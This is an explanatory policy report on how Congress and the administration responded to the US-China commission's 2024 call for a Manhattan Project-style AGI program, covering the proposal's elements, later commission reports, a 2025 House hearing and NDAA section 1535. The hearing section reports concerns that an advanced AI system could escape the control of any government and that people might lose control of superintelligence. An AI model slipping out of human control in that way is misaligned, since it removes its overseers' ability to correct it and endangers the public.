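# What Congress and the White House did with the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

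## The commission and what it proposed

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to start a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its model was the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs. AGI usually means a computer system that could match or outdo people at any kind of mental work. Nobody had built one, though OpenAI, Google and several other companies were spending heavily to try. The commission wanted the federal government to join the effort, using public money and legal powers it mostly reserves for weapons programs, so that the United States would build AGI before China.

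A recommendation of this kind becomes a program only if Congress passes laws and provides money, and an administration hires people, signs contracts and starts the work.

### An adviser without powers

Congress created the commission in October 2000, in that year's defense policy act, while lawmakers were settling the terms on which China would join the world trading system. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, said on *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, that Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China but wanted somebody to watch both China and the executive branch afterwards. The charter published by USCC accordingly gives the commission the single job of monitoring, investigating and reporting on what trade and economic ties with China mean for American national security.

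The commission has twelve members. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose three, so each party's leaders fill half the seats. The president pro tempore formally appoints the Senate leaders' choices. Members serve renewable terms of about two years, hold security clearances and have one vote each. They may hold hearings and request information from the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. By December 1 each year, they must send Congress a report, in unclassified and classified form, with recommendations for Congress, the president or both.

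The commission cannot introduce a bill, spend money on anything but its own work, or give orders to an agency, and its charter does not require Congress to vote on its recommendations or even reply to them. Its influence comes from persuasion and its members' contacts. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. He also said that China policy is regularly included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. He was speaking as an interested party, but a commissioner's idea can become a bill or an amendment in this way if a member of Congress adopts it.

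USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) runs to almost 800 pages and makes 32 recommendations. The commissioners marked ten of them as the most important and put the AGI program first. In the opening letter, the chairman, Robin Cleveland, and the vice chair, Reva Price, reported six public hearings, 59 witnesses and a unanimous vote of all 12 members to approve the report. Appointees of both parties' leaders therefore backed the AGI program, but as part of the whole report, and the letter mentions no separate vote on it.

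### How the idea reached the report

The recommendation appears at the front of a chapter on emerging technologies that contains almost nothing about AGI in particular. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) compared the two countries on AI inputs, mainly chips, computing power, models and data, and judged that the United States was ahead in most of them. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world market for cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet), against roughly 8 percent for the three largest Chinese ones. On models, the commission quoted the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had estimated that China was at least two years behind. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing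 an AI Arms Race*, found that the term AGI occurs in the report only where the commission recommends racing to build it.

That pattern fits what is known of the proposal's origin, since the idea seems to have come more from a few commissioners than from the staff who researched the chapter. Kuiken has said that the idea was his. In February 2025 he told Axios about the moment when he "put this idea on the table" (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025), and he later told ChinaTalk that two fellow commissioners, Jacob Helberg and Cliff Sims, had worked on it with him. This is his own account, given after the fact, but he gave it openly and named the others involved.

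Kuiken had spent two decades as a congressional aide, on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and then as senior national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who appointed him to the commission. Sims, a Republican, had worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term and then in a senior post under the director of national intelligence. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the Pentagon and other customers. Palantir could plausibly have competed for contracts under the program he was helping to propose.

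If Kuiken raised the idea as a commissioner, he did so between February and November, after the hearing of February 1, 2024, on which the chapter draws. The hearing transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), begins by listing seven commissioners, including Helberg but not Kuiken or Sims. Helberg ran the hearing with Michael Wessel, and a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) addressed them as co-chairs in CSET's testimony of the same title.

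He told Axios he had argued to his colleagues that they should assume China might at any moment turn out to be further along than anyone thought, and that they should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time. When the commission released its report, he said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Helberg went further, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Anna Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

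Helberg's and Kuiken's arguments need different evidence. Helberg made a claim about what China was doing, and Lovely objected that the report contained nothing to support it. Kuiken's argument rests on how little Washington could know and how much it stood to lose, so it would hold even if China turned out not to be doing what Helberg claimed. That makes it harder to refute but also hard to limit, since the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any important technology where a rival can keep secrets.

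The idea was also circulating outside the commission. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the US government would end up running a national project to build it. People in Washington and Silicon Valley read it widely that summer. It is unclear whether any of the three commissioners took the idea from him. Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner when he described the proposal's origin to Axios or to ChinaTalk, and the essays' appearance five months before the commission's report is not evidence that they influenced it. OpenAI had published a blueprint for national AI strategy the week before the commission reported, and Tong noted that the company had also called for more government funding.

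### The original Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began in 1942, when American officials feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it under General Leslie Groves, who controlled research, construction and security and answered to a handful of senior officials. Scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in a laboratory that the University of California managed for the government. Most of the workers and money went into producing uranium and plutonium, for which Groves depended on industry. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran plants that separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. The government owned these plants and everything they produced. Congress paid about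 $2 billion, largely through Army budget lines whose real purpose few members knew. Within days of his appointment, Groves also secured access to the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, which he could use to move his orders ahead of a supplier's other work. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following month.

### The four elements

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) sets out the whole AGI proposal in one paragraph and two bullet points. The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The version on the commission's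 website, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" instead of "surpass", and several newspapers copied it.) Lovely pointed out that this sets two standards. A system that equals human capabilities in every domain may still be a worse mathematician than the best living one, so a program could meet the first standard and miss the second.

The commissioners asked Congress for a program dedicated to acquiring AGI, funding for it, broad multiyear contracting authority, and a DX rating. The government can do any one of these without the others.

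A dedicated program would normally start with an authorization, which is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it without supplying the money. The commission's own charter, for example, authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the commission's work in fiscal year 2001 and every year after that. That provision moves no money out of the Treasury, so the commission cannot pay salaries from it alone. An AGI program with only an authorization would have a name, a purpose and perhaps a director, but no money to buy computers.

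Funding takes an appropriation, a law that supplies money from the Treasury for a stated purpose. The commission can pay its staff only because Congress also includes a dollar amount for it in a spending act. If Congress left that amount out one year, the commission would still exist in law, with its twelve seats and its duty to report, but it would have to rely on money left from earlier years. Congress often authorizes more than it later appropriates, and different committees handle authorization and appropriation bills, so a recommendation can win support in one committee and stall in another. The commissioners' phrase "establish and fund" covers both steps.

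Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases in one contract. Agencies generally buy one budget year at a time, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. The Navy uses multiyear authority to buy its Virginia-class attack submarines. One contract covers boats that the shipyards will begin over about five years, so the yards and their suppliers can order materials in bulk and hire workers for future jobs. Congress usually grants the authority for one named weapon at a time. The commissioners wanted it to be "broad", and they wanted the executive branch to use it with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". The authority is attractive for AI because a large data center and its power supply take years to build, and a company will commit to them sooner if its customer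 has already committed too.

The DX rating determines whose order a supplier fills first. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can attach a rating to an order for goods it needs for national defense. Suppliers must fill orders with the ordinary rating, DO, before unrated commercial orders, and orders rated DX before all others. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates used the DX rating for the MRAP, a heavily armored truck that American troops in Iraq needed for protection against roadside bombs. This gave its manufacturers priority for scarce armor steel and tires. If an AI data center had a DX rating, a factory with one electrical transformer ready to ship would have to send it to the data center before a city utility, even if the utility had ordered months earlier.

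The commissioners asked for the DX rating on "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a very broad category that could include chips, servers, cooling equipment, transformers and perhaps gas turbines. A priority rating makes other customers wait, but it helps less as more orders carry it, because DX orders have no priority over one another. The commissioners wanted Congress to order the defense secretary to assign the rating. He could already do so in 2024 without a new law, so an administration could have adopted this part of the proposal without Congress.

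### What the commissioners left open

The text gives little detail for a proposal to copy the largest weapons project of the Second World War, and it contains no budget. Tong remarked on the day of release that the commission had given no specific investment strategies. The commissioners attached no dollar figure to their proposals on quantum technology and biotechnology either, so the omission may just reflect their usual practice.

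USCC did not say which agency should run the AGI program or when it should be finished, though its other recommendations were more specific. For a task force on export controls, the commissioners named five departments that should send people, said that it should report to the national security adviser, and asked that it have its own budget and staff. They wanted a report on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada within 90 days and a classified assessment of Chinese military electronics within 60. The AGI recommendation mentions the defense secretary only to assign the DX rating, and it gives contracting authority to "the executive branch" without naming a department. The Energy Department, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department or a new agency could have claimed the program or left it to another.

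The commissioners also did not choose between a government laboratory and contracts with companies. The reference to AI, cloud and data center firms suggests contracts, but the words "Manhattan Project-like" and "acquiring" could also describe a laboratory that the government would own. Three months later Kuiken told Axios that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had both relied on contracts with industry. Contractors did do most of the building, but his comparison leaves out ownership. DuPont ran Hanford for a government that owned the reactors and the plutonium. In 2024 the leading AI companies owned their models and sold access to them. The commissioners did not explain in the recommendation whether "acquiring" AGI meant that the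 government would own such a system, have first use of it, or see an American company finish ahead of a Chinese one. They also wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership", which is closer to the last of these and would require far less of the government.

The text also has no provision for AI safety, meaning the work of keeping advanced systems under human control and preventing them from doing serious harm. It does not require testing a system before use, limit what the program might build, or include a plan for what to do if its builders could not control a system. In the report's chapter on emerging technologies, USCC did describe China's part in international talks on AI risk, including the 2023 summit in Britain and a closed meeting with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners also asked that safety remain "a top priority" when they recommended a review of the rules for commercial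 space companies. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AI, he answered that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government, but acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" which would have to be confronted. He said little about whether anyone could control the technology.

The commission's text gives no budget or deadline, so a later federal effort cannot be judged too small or too late by the commission's own standard. The commission did call for a program dedicated to acquiring AGI, funding for it, broad multiyear contracting authority, and a DX rating. These four elements can be checked against laws, spending acts, contracts and orders, and the rest of this report uses them to measure what Congress and the White House did.

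## What became of the commission's advice

The commissioners published their report two weeks after the 2024 election. The sitting Congress had about six weeks left, and its negotiators had nearly finished that year's NDAA. Any bill still pending would die when the new Congress met on January 3, 2025. Supporters of the AGI proposal would have to get it through the next Congress, in practice as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

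### From a report to a law

The commission starts promoting its advice through meetings. Its staff in 2025 included a director of congressional affairs and a congressional liaison, according to USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The commissioners also promote the advice themselves, and Axios reported that they were still circulating the 2024 report among lawmakers and administration officials three months after it came out. Attention is hard to get. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that people on Capitol Hill spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks at problems on the horizon or beyond it. The AGI plan was one of those distant concerns, since nobody had yet built the technology.

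A member of Congress then has to put the idea into a bill, and each chamber refers the bill to the committees responsible for its subject. Even a narrow proposal can be divided among several committees. Kuiken explained that the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have jurisdiction over export controls and sanctions, and that several other committees have a stake. The AGI proposal would have been harder to assign because the commissioners had named no agency to run the program, so no committee had an obvious claim to it. Senate Banking and House Financial Services oversee the Defense Production Act, which is the basis for the DX rating. The two Armed Services committees oversee Pentagon contracts, other committees oversee the Energy Department's laboratories, and the appropriations committees control the money.

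Few bills get a floor vote of their own, so sponsors try to attach theirs to a larger bill that is sure to pass. For China policy, that is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. An amendment that one chamber adds to the NDAA may still be dropped, because the members who negotiate the final text usually leave out a provision if the leaders of the committee with jurisdiction over it object.

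One of the commission's successes followed this route closely. In 2017 the commissioners proposed changes to how the government screens foreign investment in American companies. Senator John Cornyn introduced a bill on the subject that November, and Congress passed it the following August as part of the NDAA. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners wrote that the 2018 law had adopted many of their proposals, but they didn't give a number. The commission's website doesn't give one either. Its list of the 2025 report's leading recommendations includes the text and chapter of origin but not what happened next, so readers can't calculate an adoption rate from it.

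### Four other recommendations

Without an adoption rate, this section relies on four individual cases. Two come from the same 2024 report as the AGI proposal, and both were prominent enough to make the headline of a trade law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. Kuiken offered the other two as examples of the commission's influence, so they are likely to overstate it.

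The commission wanted Congress to end the de minimis exemption, which allowed parcels worth $800 or less to enter the United States without duty. Online sellers such as Shein and Temu had built their American business on it. Before Congress acted, President Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods by order in February 2025, restored it within days as parcels piled up at airports, and ended it for China and Hong Kong on May 2. In July, Congress voted to repeal it for every country from July 2027 in that year's large tax and spending law. The commission's influence is hard to judge because American textile makers and members of both parties had been attacking the exemption for years.

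Permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) is the legal status that gives Chinese goods the same basic tariffs as goods from most other countries. Two months after the commissioners called for its repeal, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Tom Suozzi, a Democrat, introduced a bill to revoke it. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered his officials to review such proposals. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. By then, Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods by order, which removed much of the reason for a law.

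The BIOSECURE Act, which Kuiken says began as a commission idea, restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies and with contractors that use their equipment. The House passed it by 306 votes to 81 in September 2024, but negotiators left it out of the NDAA that December. Some members had objected that early versions singled out companies by name. The sponsors revised the bill to have the White House budget office draw up the list of companies instead. This version went into the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

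Outbound investment screening lets the government block or monitor American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Kuiken told ChinaTalk only that ideas of this sort came either from the commission or from members of Congress. The Senate voted 91 to 6 for a weak version in 2023, but it was left out of the final NDAA after the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee opposed it. A stronger version was added to a spending bill in December 2024, then dropped when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the whole bill. President Biden had meanwhile set up a screening program by executive order, which the Treasury began to enforce in January 2025. Leland Miller, another commissioner, complained on the same podcast that Congress had still not given the program a lasting basis in law. "Administrations are fleeting, but Congress is forever," he said. Congress passed such a law soon afterwards,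 in the same NDAA that carried the BIOSECURE Act.

Three of the four are now law. They restrict what private companies may import, sell or invest in, and none required the government to buy anything on a large scale. The main public expense is the officials who enforce the rules. Repealing the de minimis exemption brings in revenue, which made it easy to fit into a budget bill. Axios had noted in February 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with that bill. BIOSECURE and outbound screening had been drafted over years, so their sponsors had time to find out who objected and change the text. On parcels and investment, presidents had already acted under existing powers, so Congress was confirming or extending policies already in force.

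The AGI proposal differed from these cases in almost every way. It would have been expensive, it came without a draft bill, and there was no federal AGI program for Congress to confirm. Only the DX rating fits the pattern, since the defense secretary could assign it under existing law, and judging by these cases it had the best chance of being adopted.

Four cases are not many, however, and PNTR shows that a low cost to the Treasury is not enough to get a recommendation adopted. Repeal would have cost the government little to administer and had sponsors in both parties, but importers would have paid for it and China would probably have retaliated. Congress also funds some expensive measures. In 2022 it provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Kuiken had worked on as an aide. Schumer, then the majority leader, was a sponsor of that law,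 and it passed after a chip shortage had idled American car plants. By January 2025 Schumer was leading the minority and no longer decided what the Senate voted on, so the commission's AGI proposal had lost its best-placed potential sponsor within weeks of publication.

### DeepSeek and two lessons from it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems despite U.S. restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The release looked like the sort of surprise Kuiken had warned his colleagues about. When Axios asked him the following month whether he felt more urgency because of it, he returned to that warning and said the country needed to act decisively to get "that strategic North Star project off the ground".

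Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said in the same interview that the timing of the news was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Both men thought the United States should stay ahead, but Kuiken wanted it to build faster, while Schriver talked about keeping chips from China. Schriver's approach had a practical advantage because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already had rules and staff in place for it.

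DeepSeek's R1 model was mixed evidence for a federal crash program. It showed that American officials could misjudge how close a rival was, but not that public money would have kept the United States further ahead, since DeepSeek was a private company working with fewer chips than its American competitors.

### The 2025 report

By November 2025 the commission's public advice on AI had moved toward Schriver's position. The new report made 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as most important, and all 12 commissioners again voted for it. Its top recommendation was an economic statecraft agency that would combine the offices handling export controls and sanctions at the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments. The agency's head would report to one cabinet member or to the president. As with the AGI program, the commissioners did not say where in the government the agency should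 sit, but they listed the offices it should absorb and the powers it should have, which a committee could use to draft a bill.

On AI itself, the commissioners asked Congress to make the Bureau of Industry and Security require tracking technology in advanced chips. They also wanted American companies to rent some of these chips to foreign customers over the internet instead of selling them, so that the companies could cut off a customer who misused them. Finally, they recommended a task force on robots and other autonomous systems.

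A search of the first 27 recommendations in the new report's comprehensive list found no public call for an AGI program, and the 28th belongs to the chapter on Hong Kong. Two of the three commissioners behind the 2024 proposal, Kuiken and Cliff Sims, were still members and voted for the new report. The third, Jacob Helberg, had left for a senior post at the State Department.

The commission later recommended parts of the 2024 proposal for other technologies. It asked for binding multiyear purchases of goods made with biotechnology. It wanted the administration to address weak supply chains by using and expanding its "industrial mobilization authorities", a phrase broad enough to cover the powers behind the DX rating. It also proposed a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run, as at Hanford, whereas the AGI proposal had left ownership open. None of these ideas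 was new to American defense policy, and the commission did not present them as leftovers from the AGI plan. But they show that it could be quite specific about contracts and ownership when it chose to be.

The commission's proposal for quantum computing was the closest successor in spirit to its AGI proposal. Quantum computers use the behavior of matter at very small scales to tackle some problems that ordinary computers can't solve. The commissioners asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning that American quantum computers should outperform conventional ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. They also wanted "significant funding", new laboratories and an institute to develop quantum software. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) called the initiative "sweeping".

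In support of the quantum recommendation, the commissioners wrote that they presumed China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had made nearly the same case for the AGI program. The quantum recommendation was still better for a legislator to work with because it had a date and named uses, so Congress could at least tell in 2030 whether the country had met the goal. Neither proposal had a dollar figure.

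Concern about AGI persisted. Miller told ChinaTalk after the report came out that a "nightmare scenario" would include China reaching AGI first and making breakthroughs in quantum code-breaking. Kuiken brought up the 2024 recommendation himself and said, "We were way ahead of the curve on that conversation." The host, Jordan Schneider, agreed that Kuiken had predicted correctly, but told him he had not needed the government because private investors had supplied a few trillion dollars.

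Kuiken's claim is fair if it is about how widely AGI was discussed. Far more people in Washington were discussing it by late 2025 than when he first raised the idea. But the recommendation may not have caused the change, and the release of several much stronger AI models in between is a simpler explanation.

### The classified annex

The second of the commission's ten leading recommendations in 2025 is a single sentence that refers Congress to a classified annex for "a recommendation and discussion relating to U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The public therefore cannot know what the commission recommended there. The commissioners receive secret briefings from the military and the intelligence agencies, and they put material in the annex when they cannot publish it.

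An AGI program would fit that description, but so would many other things, such as a plan to sabotage Chinese chipmaking or a warning about a particular weapon. Schneider jokingly asked Kuiken to blink twice if the annex contained a "Manhattan Project for Unobtainium". Kuiken told him to look at the annex, then immediately reminded him that the previous year's top recommendation had been a Manhattan-style project for AGI. The reminder may have been a hint. Kuiken, who has kept secrets for years, could equally have been steering the conversation toward something he was free to discuss, as Schneider had just mentioned a "Manhattan Project".

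The commission dropped the AGI program from its public recommendations in 2025, though it may have repeated the call in secret. A secret recommendation has no more force than a public one, and Congress would still have to act on it. Congress could also do that in secret, since the annual defense and intelligence bills have classified annexes.

### From AGI to factories and data

In March 2026 the commission published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), that is in tension with the original proposal. Its glossary repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI alongside a Chinese term that English translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong wrote that in Chinese policy documents the term means AI that is useful across many fields, with an emphasis on things like factory productivity, and does not imply a match for human intelligence.

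This weakens Helberg's statement that China was racing toward AGI, at least as a description of government policy. An official plan that seems in translation to call for AGI may actually call for better inspection cameras. Chinese companies may have different aims from the government, though, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal.

Luong's main argument was about a different kind of race. In the first of the two loops in the title, most leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and adapt, and other programmers improve them, which attracts more users and more improvements. The second loop is in Chinese industry. A factory adapts a small, cheap model to a task such as spotting defects, using the model produces data that competitors can't copy from the internet, and engineers use that data to improve the next version. Luong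 reported that camera data and AI had cut repair rates by 20 percent at one plant in Guangdong.

American companies were well ahead in the size of their models. By Luong's figures, the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. The 2024 proposal would have added public money to this side of the competition but done little about the factories. Luong thought American policy as a whole might be aimed at "the wrong layer of the competition", because restrictions on advanced chips do not stop a manufacturer from using a small model that hardly needs them.

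Luong acknowledged that the argument depends on the economic value of AI moving from the largest models to small specialized ones. If a system that met the commission's definition of AGI arrived before that shift, it could presumably design better factory software too, and the lead in large models would matter most. A staff analyst wrote the paper, so it does not bind the commissioners.

Kuiken, however, was moving the same way. He had become vice chair by August 2026, when the commission released a staff brief on China's efforts to turn data into an economic asset, USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). He discussed the brief with Reuters and, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), said the commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to develop a national data strategy and study how the government could treat data as an asset.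 The report comes from a Shanghai news site openly hostile to the commission and quotes him in translation, so the wording may be off. The substance is plausible, because a data initiative appeared in the commission's next annual report.

The same article reported that Kuiken had led a commission delegation to China in July, the first in seven years, and had complained that the Chinese side turned down many of the meetings the delegation requested. The commissioners still had little direct access to the people building the technology they were trying to judge.

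### The 2026 report

The commission released its latest report on November 18, 2026. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has two chapters on technology. One covers data, and the other covers what the commissioners call the AI stack, the chain of products from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarized the 30 recommendations in Chinese. (The broadcaster had its own interest in the commission, which a year earlier had asked Congress to restore its funding.)

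On AI, the commissioners wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone could use Chinese open models in critical infrastructure, national security work or other sensitive settings. They also proposed a federal data initiative and asked Congress to make exporters of advanced AI chips prove that a sale to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed, including for high-speed memory and the packaging that joins chips together.

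Like the DX rating, this last proposal, from 2026, would put American AI ahead of other customers for scarce parts. But it would only hold back sales to China, and an American data center would still compete with every other American buyer on price. It would require less of the government than the DX rating, and it would amend an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It resembles the commission recommendations that Congress has adopted in both respects.

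Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program, but it does not describe all 30 recommendations, so the commissioners may still have included the idea. The chapter titles do not mention AGI either. The last ten entries on USCC's *All Announcements* page before the report, from August 26 to November 10, 2026, include a glossary of AI terms but nothing about a federal program to build AGI. If the commissioners repeated their 2024 call, they gave it much less prominence than before.

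## Bills, hearings and defense policy in Congress

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create the program the commission wanted. Keyword searches of bills, committee documents and hearing transcripts from November 2024 to early December 2026 looked for mentions of the recommendation, of AGI, and of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They found bills to study advanced AI, test it and keep it away from China, but none under which the government would build or buy AGI. The searches did not cover all of the more than ten thousand bills filed in each two-year Congress, so they may have missed an obscure one. They would probably have found any bill that got a hearing or a vote, but not a provision in a classified annex.

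### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

Members did refer to the Manhattan Project at a hearing on AI that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on June 25, 2025, with John Moolenaar in the chair. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), compares AI to the Manhattan Project twice but does not mention the commission. Congress held many other hearings on AI in this period, and the search could have missed a passing reference in one of them.

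Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the committee that the country should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He said the first nation to reach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would probably be the superpower of the century. He then asked a witness, Jack Clark, whether the comparison was sound. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called it partly a "dis-analogy" because private companies had created the most advanced AI and were still building it. He thought one part was worth copying, the priority the wartime government gave to essential resources, which he said for AI were electricity and computing power on American soil.

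Clark's answer is close to the reasoning behind the DX rating, but neither he nor Torres proposed a rating. Torres wanted to talk about a budget bill then before Congress that would have repealed most tax credits for clean energy. He said that China had added about eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, and that limiting the supply of power in the middle of an arms race was self-destructive.

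Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" and said in the same speech that neither the government nor the taxpayer could do it alone. He cited the $500 billion for Stargate as an example of American commitment and credited it to President Trump. Stargate is a data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, and most of the money was supposed to come from private investors. Nunn also promoted his own bill, the AI PLAN Act, which he described as a way to keep departments from each running their own AI policy. Both men used the Manhattan Project to mean urgency and scale, but neither proposed the public ownership or Treasury money that had produced the bomb.

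The witnesses did not propose them either. Clark wanted stronger export controls, more federal capacity to test AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, warned that Americans would "never out-authoritarian the authoritarians". He also said it would be a mistake to "let the free market rule", but he wanted the government to be a reliable customer for AI in areas vital to national security and to slow China down.

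Nobody at the hearing argued that the United States should stop competing, but Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee there were two races. He wanted the United States to win the first, an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system no matter who built it. He urged Congress to set up a classified program to test for that danger, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

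Several Democrats took up this second concern. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Jacob Helberg had said much the same when the commission's report came out, and Krishnamoorthi offered no more evidence than Helberg had. But he wanted a quite different remedy. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people, and he said nobody should release any AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts repeated that the country had to win the race, but he also wanted an international agreement, modeled on the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken told him the world was very far from such an agreement.

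Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether a system that escaped the control of any government, including her own, could become an independent actor that every country would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. Her question was awkward for the commission's case because getting there first doesn't help if nobody can control the system. Michael Kuiken's reply to such fears, that he would rather Washington had the capability than Beijing, is a good answer if the danger lies in who owns it.

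### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The measure Congress has enacted that comes closest to the commission's proposal is section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which set up a committee to prepare the Pentagon for AGI.

The idea of an AGI steering committee dates to at least July 2025, when a standalone Senate bill, S. 2604, proposed one. The bill's text on congress.wiki already has the reporting date and closing date that ended up in the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) traces section 1535 to one provision in the Senate's defense bill and another in the House's. The compromise that negotiators published called the panel the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) shows that AGI was still a large part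 of its job.

The full text is short, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces it. Congress told the defense secretary to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its co-chairs. It must meet at least once every three months. Its members have to do six things:

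- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess what adversaries are doing with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- work out how advanced AI would affect military operations;
- draw up a strategy for adopting it, with ways for humans to override it;
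- develop defenses against an adversary's use of it.

The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of that year.

This falls far short of the four elements. The committee is partly dedicated to AGI, but its task is to prepare for systems that others will presumably build. Congress gave it no money, no contracting authority and no DX rating. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the members could disagree about what they are preparing for.

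The committee's work could lead to something bigger, because Congress could later use its estimate of the resources needed to write an authorization. The committee's strategy has to cover "broad resource requirements", including funding, personnel and infrastructure, along with measurable goals to guide the Pentagon's budget. Its thirteen named members include the department's chief financial officer and the under secretaries in charge of research, intelligence and weapons buying. If the Pentagon ever wanted an AGI program, most of the people who would have to agree to it would already be on the committee.

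Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the deadline or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they didn't happen. They also pointed out that the committee has no staff of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worried that very senior officials would delegate the work to subordinates, who would aim to produce a report that satisfied Congress. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues took his interest as a hopeful sign, and thought even one persistent member of Congress could keep the committee from becoming a formality.

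The rest of the law treats the Pentagon mainly as a buyer and user of AI. Of its nearly two dozen AI provisions, those that Basumallik and colleagues considered most important cover matters such as how to assess the models the department uses, where its staff can safely experiment with them, and what security measures contractors must have. The law also banned certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. Another section, according to Lawfare, directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. This slightly resembles General Groves's wartime secrecy, except that the guidance is for technology that belongs to private companies, while Groves was guarding government property.

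### The next defense bill

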